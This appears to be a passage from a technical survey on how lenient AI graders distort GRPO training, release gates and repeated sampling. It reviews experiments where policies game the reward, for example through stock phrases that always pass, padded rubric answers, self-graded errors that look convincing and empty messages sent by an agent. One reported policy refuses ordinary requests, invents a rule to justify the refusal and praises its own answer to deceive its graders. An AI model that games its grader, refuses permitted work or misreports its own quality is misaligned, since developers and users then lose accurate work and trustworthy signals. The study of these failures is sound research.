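GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers in a group. If the grader accepts all eight answers, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the strength of the update from a group is exactly σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of eight, σ is 0.5 when the grader accepts four answers, 0.33 when it accepts seven, and 0 when it accepts all or none.

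If the grader accepts each answer independently with probability a, the chance that a group of n answers gets identical verdicts is

a<sup>n</sup> + (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>.

When the grader accepts 90% of answers, 43% of groups of eight contain only accepted answers, and the policy learns nothing from them. When the grader accepts 98%, the share of such groups rises to 85%.

A perfect grader also produces uniform groups once the policy is good, when little is left to learn, but a lenient grader produces them too early. The hypothetical grader accepts 90% of answers when only 71% are good. Real graders can be worse. On the hard computer tasks described earlier, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5% of failed runs. At that rate, even a policy that always failed would have all eight runs accepted in 89% of groups.

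However, answers to the same prompt are not independent, which makes groups with identical verdicts more common. If a grader accepts every answer to half the prompts and 80% of the answers to the other half, it still accepts 90% overall, but 58% of groups of eight contain only accepted answers. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using 215,608 mathematics problems that a Llama model had tried 64 times each. Many problems were very easy or very hard for the model, so 44% of groups of eight would have had identical verdicts, as would 17% of groups of 64.

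Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found that an even higher share of groups, 65%, had identical verdicts. The study covered about 25,000 groups of eight answers by a small Qwen model. If every answer had the same chance of passing, only about 9% of groups would have had identical verdicts. The grading errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts gave about as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent ones. Differences in difficulty probably explain much of this, but Xin did not separate them from errors that the answers share for other reasons, such as an unusual format. The graders were rule-based programs, so the correlation may differ for AI graders.

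A developer can discard uniform groups and sample new ones, as a variant of GRPO called DAPO does. With a very lenient grader, this requires a lot of extra sampling. At an acceptance rate of 98%, it takes nearly seven groups on average to find one with mixed verdicts. Discarding groups also can't recover the bad answers that the grader accepted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of uniform groups from the first step, because learning can stop while other measures still look fine.

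### When one kind of bad answer always passes

J is an average over all the bad answers the policy currently writes. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are good, 49% are ordinary bad answers, and 1% are bad answers that open with one stock phrase. The grader accepts 90% of the good answers, 5% of the ordinary bad ones, and every answer with the phrase. Its false-accept rate is only 6.9% and its J is 0.83, far better than for either of the two imaginary graders.

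But an answer with the phrase earns an average reward of 1, while a good answer earns 0.9. Suppose each type grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its own reward minus the policy's average reward, a rule that Rad and colleagues derive for one form of training. The result, in arbitrary units of time, is as follows:

| Training time | Good answers | Answers with the phrase | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
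| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 87% | 13% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 40 | 48% | 52% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 11% | 89% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

At first the policy improves quickly because it stops giving ordinary bad answers. Most of the remaining errors are then ones the grader always passes, so J falls below zero even though the grader hasn't changed. From that point the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. A developer who measured J only before training would have expected the training to succeed.

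An exploit may spread more slowly under plain GRPO. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO, common types of answer gain an extra advantage from being common, so a rare exploit can become rarer for a while before it spreads.

In this example the phrase wins because the grader sometimes rejects good answers. If it accepted them all, the rule would keep the ratio of phrase answers to good ones at 1 to 50. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that accepted errors can multiply even then, because one set of model parameters produces every kind of answer. Let u<sub>G</sub>, u<sub>E</sub> and u<sub>R</sub> be the directions in which changing the parameters most raises the (log) probability of good answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. If q is the share of accepted answers that are errors, this share grows when

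(u<sub>E</sub> − u<sub>G</sub>) · (u<sub>G</sub> − u<sub>R</sub>) + q × |u<sub>E</sub> − u<sub>G</sub>|² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favors good answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over good answers. Learning to write more confidently might have this effect, if confident errors are the ones that pass. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so accepted errors can contribute to their own growth. But the first term can be negative and stop that growth.

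Good answers can increase even when errors make up a larger share of accepted answers. If the grader's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 85% and errors rise from 10% to 12% of accepted answers, good answers increase from 72% to 74.8% of the total. If errors rise to 16% instead, the reward is the same, but good answers fall slightly, to 71.4%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record alone whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. The record contains prompts, answers, verdicts and updates, all of which would be identical in either case. The proof assumes that whoever examines the record knows nothing else about which answers are correct, so it doesn't apply to someone who can check a sample of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues propose such audits as the remedy.

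The damage an exploitable error does also depends on the quality of the answers that trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) consider a grader that accepts every answer containing a certain word, right or wrong. They average the advantages that a perfect grader would assign to the answers containing the word. If this "conditional advantage" is positive, those answers tend to be better than the rest. The policy then learns to use the word, every answer passes, and learning stops at a plateau. If it is negative and the word is common at the start, training rewards worse work and performance can collapse. If it is negative and the word is rare, the word tends to disappear before it does harm. The same false-accept rate can therefore lead to very different results, as it did in their experiments.

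These calculations are only a partial guide to real training. *Checking the Checkers* notes that no theory of exploitable errors yet exists for methods that compare answers within a group, and the analysis by Moya and colleagues uses a simpler training rule. Errors concentrated on certain tasks also do not always spread to others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a run in which wrongly granted rewards clustered on predictable programming tasks, but performance on unseen tasks stayed within a preset margin.

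### What gets through a release gate

A release gate compares each output with a fixed standard, so nothing cancels the leniency. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, 800 good and 200 bad. The lenient grader passes 768 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, which reduces the share of bad outputs from 20% before the gate to 16.3% after it. The table compares this with several alternatives.

| Gate | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Share of passed outputs that are bad |
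|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | 768 | 150 | 16.3% |
| The same, followed by an identical grader | 768 | 150 | 16.3% |
| The same, followed by an independent grader with the same error rates | 737 | 113 | 13.2% |
| Majority vote of three independent lenient graders | 796 | 169 | 17.5% |
| Grader that accepts 96% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones | 768 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Strict grader | 480 | 10 | 2.0% |

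Each gate multiplies the ratio of bad outputs to good ones by f ÷ t, which is 0.78 for the lenient grader. The quality of what passes depends more on f ÷ t than on J. The extremely strict grader mentioned earlier has the same J but accepts 25% of good outputs and 4% of bad ones, so only 3.8% of the outputs it passes would be bad. However, it would also reject 600 good outputs, which few developers could accept.

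Adding more lenient gates is an inefficient way to filter out bad outputs. Getting the share of accepted outputs that are bad below 5% would take seven independent gates in a row, which together would reject a quarter of the good outputs. Lowering one grader's false-accept rate to 20% achieves almost the same result and rejects only 4% of the good outputs.

A majority vote can make the gate worse. Three independent graders that each accept 75% of bad outputs will approve 84% of them by majority, because voting makes the graders' more likely verdict even more likely. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that voting lowers the quality of what passes exactly when it increases the acceptance of bad answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones.

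Real graders also share many of their mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight AI graders on a set of mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six graders. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a grader picked at random, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Applied to the 1,000 outputs in the example, both sets of rates would leave the share of bad outputs at about 12%. But on a set of difficult science questions, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, which made the extra verdicts worthwhile.

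Errors compound when a developer uses the same grader for training and for release. At time 40 in the stock-phrase example, 52% of the policy's answers are bad, and all the bad answers contain the phrase. If the same grader decided which answers to release, it would pass all the bad ones and reject a tenth of the good ones. Of the answers it passed, 55% would be bad, slightly more than the 52% if every answer were released without grading.

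Filtering training data also works like a gate. Some developers generate many answers, keep those that pass, and train a new model on them. With the lenient grader and the same mix of outputs, 16.3% of the training examples would be bad. If the grader gives scores and the developer keeps everything above a fixed mark, a constant offset affects which answers are kept, although it would cancel in GRPO.

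### Why more samples don't help

Some systems generate several answers to a question and submit one that the grader accepts. Generating more answers raises the chance that at least one is right, but it doesn't make the grader better at recognizing it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that repeated sampling can't reduce the probability that a wrong answer passes, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power a developer uses.

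Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. With N samples, the probability of submitting a good answer is

(g × t ÷ a) × [1 − (1 − a)<sup>N</sup>],

where g is again the share of good answers and a the share that the grader accepts. The second part is the chance that the grader accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first part is the share of accepted answers that are good, which doesn't depend on N. For the outputs in the gate example it is 83.7%, so a randomly chosen accepted answer has a 16.3% chance of being bad whether the system draws one sample or a thousand.

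The ceiling is much lower on harder questions. The table shows the results when only 20% of the model's answers are good.

| Samples | At least one good answer exists | Lenient grader submits a good answer | Strict grader submits a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.0% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 24.2% | 61.9% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 24.2% | 74.6% |

The lenient grader does better with a single sample, because the strict one often rejects the only good answer. As the number of samples grows, the strict grader's false rejects matter less, since the samples usually include another good answer, but nothing similar makes up for false accepts.

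Extra samples can make the submitted answers less reliable when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the model gets 90% of its answers right on half the questions and 1% right on the other half. With one sample, the strict grader accepts few answers to the hard questions, so 91% of submitted answers are right. With unlimited samples, the system submits an answer to every hard question, usually a wrong one, and only 55% of submitted answers are right. The system gets more questions right but also gives many more wrong answers. If wrong answers do harm, the best number of samples is limited, and in tests by Stroebl and colleagues it was often below ten.

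A different ceiling applies if the system submits the answer with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. As the number of samples grows, its accuracy approaches the share of good answers among those with the very highest scores. This share can be much higher than the share among all accepted answers if the grader reserves its top scores for good work. But if the highest-scoring answers are persuasive errors, accuracy can be lower than it would be with a random accepted answer.

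## Training experiments in which wrongly rewarded errors multiplied

A lenient grader does the most damage in training when the policy can learn to make the errors the grader accepts. Researchers have observed this with rubric graders in medicine and science, with programs that check only part of an answer, and with models that grade their own mathematics. The reward kept rising while answer quality stalled or fell. The grader's average leniency mattered less than whether it ranked answers correctly and how often the policy already made the errors the grader accepted.

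### Rubric grading in medicine and science

The most detailed of these experiments comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as met.

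In each subject, two training runs differed only in the grader. One used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheap OpenAI model. The other used a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs considerably more to run. A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training.

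Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 questions every 25 steps to track the errors it was learning from training. At each test, they listed the criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Criteria wrongly denied before training | Exploitation rate during training |
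|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both error columns count a verdict as wrong when it differs from the panel's majority verdict, and both give errors as a share of all criteria, met or unmet. The false-accept rates are higher than the wrong-credit figures because they are shares of unmet criteria only.

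Under the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the reward calculated from the panel's marks improved much less and then leveled off. Under the strong grader, the two rewards rose together. Larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. Their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although they earned higher marks from the panel.

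The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise because genuine improvements become rarer, even if the policy isn't finding new errors any faster. Some new credits probably also come from chance differences between one answer and the next, which may be why the rate in science was already 63% at the first measurement. Still, the panel judged that most of what the weak grader newly rewarded late in training was not an improvement.

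Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The starting model's score, inferred from these figures, was about 0.23, so training with the lenient grader was still useful but went on too long.

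The training reward did not reveal this, because it was highest at or near the last test in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that did not require the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as long as the panel's marks were improving. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the marks peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

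### What the graders wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only some parts of the criterion, such as naming a drug when the criterion also asked for its dose. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer implied but didn't state, or a claim without the reasoning the criterion required. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or a discussion of the right topic, in place of the specific point.

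The first kind of error occurred even though the grading prompt said to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so repeating the instruction is unlikely to be enough. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate items might work better, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made almost the same mix of errors, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect general weaknesses of rubric grading rather than one model's blind spots. The similarity might also come partly from the method, since the same two models described and sorted all the errors.

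### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model's answers with those of the medical policy trained by the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

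In ratings made without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. Overall quality fell by about one point. The answers had become 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as facts, warnings or formatting, and under 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for faults to avoid. Listing every way an answer could be wrong or bloated is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention.

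A stronger grader reduced the damage but did not remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points under the weak grader and about 1 point under the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

However, the prompt for the comparison without the rubric told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard in medicine, but it favors the starting model's shorter answers. No physicians compared the answers, so it is unclear how many would have agreed with the panel. HealthBench scores can't resolve this either, since about three-quarters of the weight in its rubrics is also on what an answer should contain.

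### An experiment with an exactly known reward

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on a panel in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task in which a program can calculate the true quality of every answer. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by a piece of software. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination, with 124,416 possible combinations. The program could check all the combinations and find every smallest set of features that was enough to determine the decision.

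The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set of features that the explanation cites. If three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three and five irrelevant ones, its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and its score is about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then replaced the exact reward with flawed ones. One checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it would give the padded explanation full marks. After 150 training steps, this grader scored the policy's explanations at 0.940 on rules not seen in training, but their true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more and more features, but its explanations did not become longer, so a check on length would have missed the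 problem.

The table compares this grader with several others. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error, the probability that a grader picks the worse of two explanations.

| Source of the reward | Selection error | True quality after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Exact score for an outdated set of rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
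| AI grader (a Claude Haiku model) | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Exact score with some features merged | 0.03 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.21 | 0.667 and 0.639 |

By the end of training, the grader with outdated rules scored the explanations 0.3 to 0.4 points too low, yet the policy improved as much as it did with the exact reward. The grader's ranking was nearly right, so most of the offset canceled when GRPO subtracted each group's average score.

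That grader was too strict, so the result is not direct evidence that uniform leniency is harmless. The run with the AI grader gives more direct evidence. At the start of training, the grader scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues expected the policy to exploit it. But the grader usually ranked explanations correctly, and the policy ended almost level with the average of the two runs on the exact reward (0.871). This was a single run with one AI grader.

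Checking only the decision failed for a different reason. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps every answer in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted their results:

damage ≈ β × s × u.

Damage is the true quality lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error on the training rules, and u is the share of steps in which the answers in a group received different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for lenient graders, which scored too high on average, and 0.77 for strict graders, which scored too low. For the same amount of misranking, lenient graders did 2.3 times as much damage (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3), probably because a lenient grader rewards a bad habit that the policy can adopt, while a strict one mostly fails to reward good work.

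A second implementation, with other software and some other models, found an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. The sufficiency grader caused a loss in all ten new runs, and in seven the loss exceeded two standard errors. The losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original experiment. About two-thirds of that original loss was improvement that the policy would have made with the exact reward, and only a third was a decline from its starting quality. The formula's constants also changed, to 0.57 and 0.18. The formula can therefore help a developer rank graders by risk, but it can't predict how much quality a run will lose.

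### Self-play and more convincing errors

Some developers let a model grade its own answers and train on the results, which requires no answer key. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without a reference answer. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected. Zhou measured accuracy with a hidden answer key that was not used in training.

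The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Its false-accept rate rose from 65% to 91%, and its Youden's J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou kept the original grader fixed and showed it the new wrong answers, it still accepted far more of them than of the earlier ones, so the rise did not come from a change in the grader. Using the same training method to reward correct answers did not cause this rise.

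The new errors also deceived graders that had taken no part in the training:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one of three training runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after self-play. Even before self-play, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, although all three graders had to agree. If their errors had been independent, it would have accepted only 24% (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76).

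Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Training against three graders evidently favored errors that look plausible to AI graders in general.

Requiring the grader to commit to its own answer first sharply reduced false accepts. Telling Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution and reject the answer when uncertain left its false-accept rate at 72%. The rate fell to 1.2% when the model had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though it could see the answer under review throughout. The same requirement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's false-accept rate to 3.5%.

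A grader that solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches can pass a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-accept rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these questions. The actual false-accept rate was 72%, so the grader was letting the answer in front of it guide its result rather than really recomputing the solution.

Zhou also used a version of this grader as the training reward. The grader solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. In three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed about the same, and even using the hidden answer key as the reward raised it by only three points. The experiment shows that the answer-first grader resists exploitation, but the training was too short to show how much a policy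 could learn from it.

The method needs a grader that can solve the problem. Here the grader could solve 93% of the questions, while the policy answered only 20% correctly because Zhou had told it not to reason at length. That gap is unusually favorable to the grader. On harder programming problems, committing to a solution first helped graders with 8 billion parameters or more but made a 1.7-billion-parameter grader slightly worse, since most of its own solutions were wrong. Krumdick and colleagues had found the same limit when they gave graders the graders' own faulty solutions as references. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out most medical advice and essays.

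Suppressing the policy's reasoning also made far more inflation possible, because it led to more wrong answers, and a grader can't overstate the share of correct answers by more than the share that are wrong. When Zhou let the policies reason normally, they were right about 76% to 88% of the time before self-play, and the overstatement afterward was only 9 to 13 points. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and grader, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

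### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A flaw in a grader matters only if the policy sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the grader accepts.

With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and passes the grader 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times per step, so the policy should exploit the first flaw sooner even though the grader catches it more often.

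The experiments used seven graders, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and 14 known kinds of worthless answer, such as meaningless text or a bare claim to be correct. The policy almost never produced these on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts before reinforcement learning began, and recorded the exposure of each.

The policy came to exploit at least one flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the flaw it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it the one with the highest false-accept rate. Lyu and colleagues then set up six runs with two flaws each, chosen so that one flaw had higher exposure and the other had either a higher false-accept rate or a higher frequency. In all six, the policy first exploited the flaw with higher exposure.

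The false-accept rate was more useful for predicting whether the policy would exploit a flaw at all. It scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while exposure scored 0.974. The false-accept rate also seemed to matter more later in training. In several runs, a second flaw appeared after the first and sometimes replaced it, and in each case the grader accepted the second flaw more often than the first.

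All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. A worthless answer that passes gains little on an easy problem, because most answers in its group also earn the reward. On a hard problem it may be the only answer that passes, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources.

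The evidence for this prediction is limited so far. The 33 main runs with added flaws started from only three versions of one small policy, and none of the three runs without added flaws led to exploitation within 300 steps. A developer can measure exposure only for flaws it already knows about, and a larger policy might find others.

Exploitation also starts sooner when a flaw tends to occur in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a grader that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight combinations of feature and task, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, after 68 to 478 steps. On each task, exploitation began earliest for the features that were more common in good answers than in bad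 ones. This agrees with Moya and colleagues' theory that accepted errors spread faster when the changes that improve answers also favor the errors. All six policies that exploited the bonus ended with lower scores on a benchmark for their own task than a policy trained without it, and four scored lower than the starting model.

In these two studies the researchers had planted either the flawed answers or the grader's bias, but exploits also arise unplanned. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Gaia2* that arose at Meta when they trained an AI agent to carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone. On search tasks, an AI grader judged only the agent's final message to the user, comparing it with the correct one. The agent learned to send long, code-like messages that contained no information, and the grader passed them. The researchers added a general check on message style,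 which stopped this. They do not report how often it happened or how much it affected the training.

### Small policies and AI panels in place of experts

The policies in these experiments were much smaller than leading commercial models. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Exploitation rose similarly at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that it is not limited to the smallest models, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger. Those might find subtler errors, or solve more problems honestly and have less to gain from exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each combination of policy and grader only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

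It is also unclear how far AI panels can stand in for experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 6,400 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and is 100 when agreement is perfect. Members of the panel scored 79 to 81 and the strong training grader scored 80, so the panel was no closer to the experts than the grader it was checking. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits given by the strong grader, and some of those credits may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. The rise in the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini in medicine is better supported, because the policy's HealthBench score fell late in the same run.

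A panel can also be too lenient to detect exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained graders to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, used them to train policies, and then had GPT-OSS-120B assess the results. When the graders scored without reasoning first, the policies earned high rewards from them, but GPT-OSS-120B detected the problem and gave the policies low marks. When the graders had learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B, it gave the policies high marks too.

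One of those policies, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to deceive both by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a rule that justified the refusal and adding a favorable review of its own answer. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 answers they inspected. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the policy's worthless answers to the baseline model's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

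Human experts have confirmed real gains from rubric training in at least one case. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, with a copy of the starting model as the grader. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. Goel and colleagues had strictly limited the plans' length because early runs had made them much longer, and this limit removed the easiest way to satisfy more criteria without writing a better plan.

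The experts compared only the starting model with the trained one, so their verdicts can't show whether quality had peaked earlier and begun to fall. Finding out would require experts to grade answers from several points in the same run, which would take a lot of time, since comparing two versions took 225 hours.

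## Training experiments in which leniency stayed contained or strictness did the harm

In several experiments, policies learned almost normally from graders that made many mistakes, or learned a wrong answer only for the question on which the grader had accepted it. In one large set of runs, making a lenient grader strict taught models to refuse whole categories of questions that they could answer. Whether the policy could find a pattern in the grader's errors explains these results better than the error rate does.

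### Random errors in test results

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much random error training can withstand. They used GRPO to train the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. During training, the researchers changed some passes to failures and some failures to passes. They then scored the model on 90 other problems using the true results.

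In the main experiment, the researchers reversed the whole group of results for a problem at once, with a fixed probability. Without reversals, the policy's score rose from 0.487 to 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the late scores by less than 1 point out of 100, and reversing 30% lowered them by 2 points. These small losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The policy's best score fell by 8 points when the researchers reversed 40% of the groups and by 30 points when they reversed half.

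The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this. Reversing every result in a group makes the best program look worst, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − 2p) × the true advantage.

At 20%, the policy still receives 60% of the signal, and that signal points in the right direction. At 50%, the signal from the tests cancels out, but the policy still improved somewhat, probably because the researchers kept a penalty for failing to produce a code block.

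The same error rate did more damage when the errors differed within a group. Reversing 10% of results for whole groups lowered performance by about 1 point, while reversing 10% for individual programs or individual tests lowered it by about 4. Errors that differ within a group scramble the ranking of its programs, and GRPO learns from that ranking. Each setting had only two runs with Qwen3 8B, but another model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar gap.

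None of this tests leniency, because the reversals rejected good work as readily as they accepted bad work. Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-accept and false-reject rates, but the design could not separate their effects. A false-accept error gave every program in the group full marks and a false-reject error gave every program zero, so in both cases the rewards were all equal and the policy learned nothing from the tests.

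In their more relevant runs, an AI grader read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests, instead of running them. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the grader kept rising. Both graders recognized over 90% of the passing results, but more of the smaller one's acceptances were wrong. The falling score and rising reward look like reward hacking, although a single run per grader can't establish it.

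Real test suites also make recurring errors. A suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time, so a policy could learn to produce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which at least a quarter of the tasks accepted some wrong solution. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in that paper's own training comparison, faulty tests added 8.37 points to the training reward but changed results on unseen problems by only 0.20. Wrongly granted reward did not grow over 800 steps.

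### Wrong answers that stayed on their own questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a grader's errors a policy carries over to new questions. In 814 runs, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. With a perfect grader, answering therefore earns more on average than "I don't know" only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Each run used 750 training questions and about as many new ones for testing.

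Most of the AI graders had no reference answers, and they were lenient at their standard settings. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 49% of Llama's wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works.

The policies memorized many of the wrong answers that earned rewards, but what they learned was mostly specific to individual questions. On training questions, a grader accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained more often than other graders did, by 34 percentage points. On new questions the gap was 3 points, about 9% as large. The result was even clearer with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen at random. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance.

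Two other results make this less reassuring. The 9% figure compares each grader with the others, so it leaves out errors they share. When the graders were compared with ones that err at random, 26% of the effect carried over. The containment also depended on a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In two runs without it, a lenient grader reduced Llama's accuracy on new questions from 74.9% to 38.6%. In another such run, a policy replied to 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its grader accepted.

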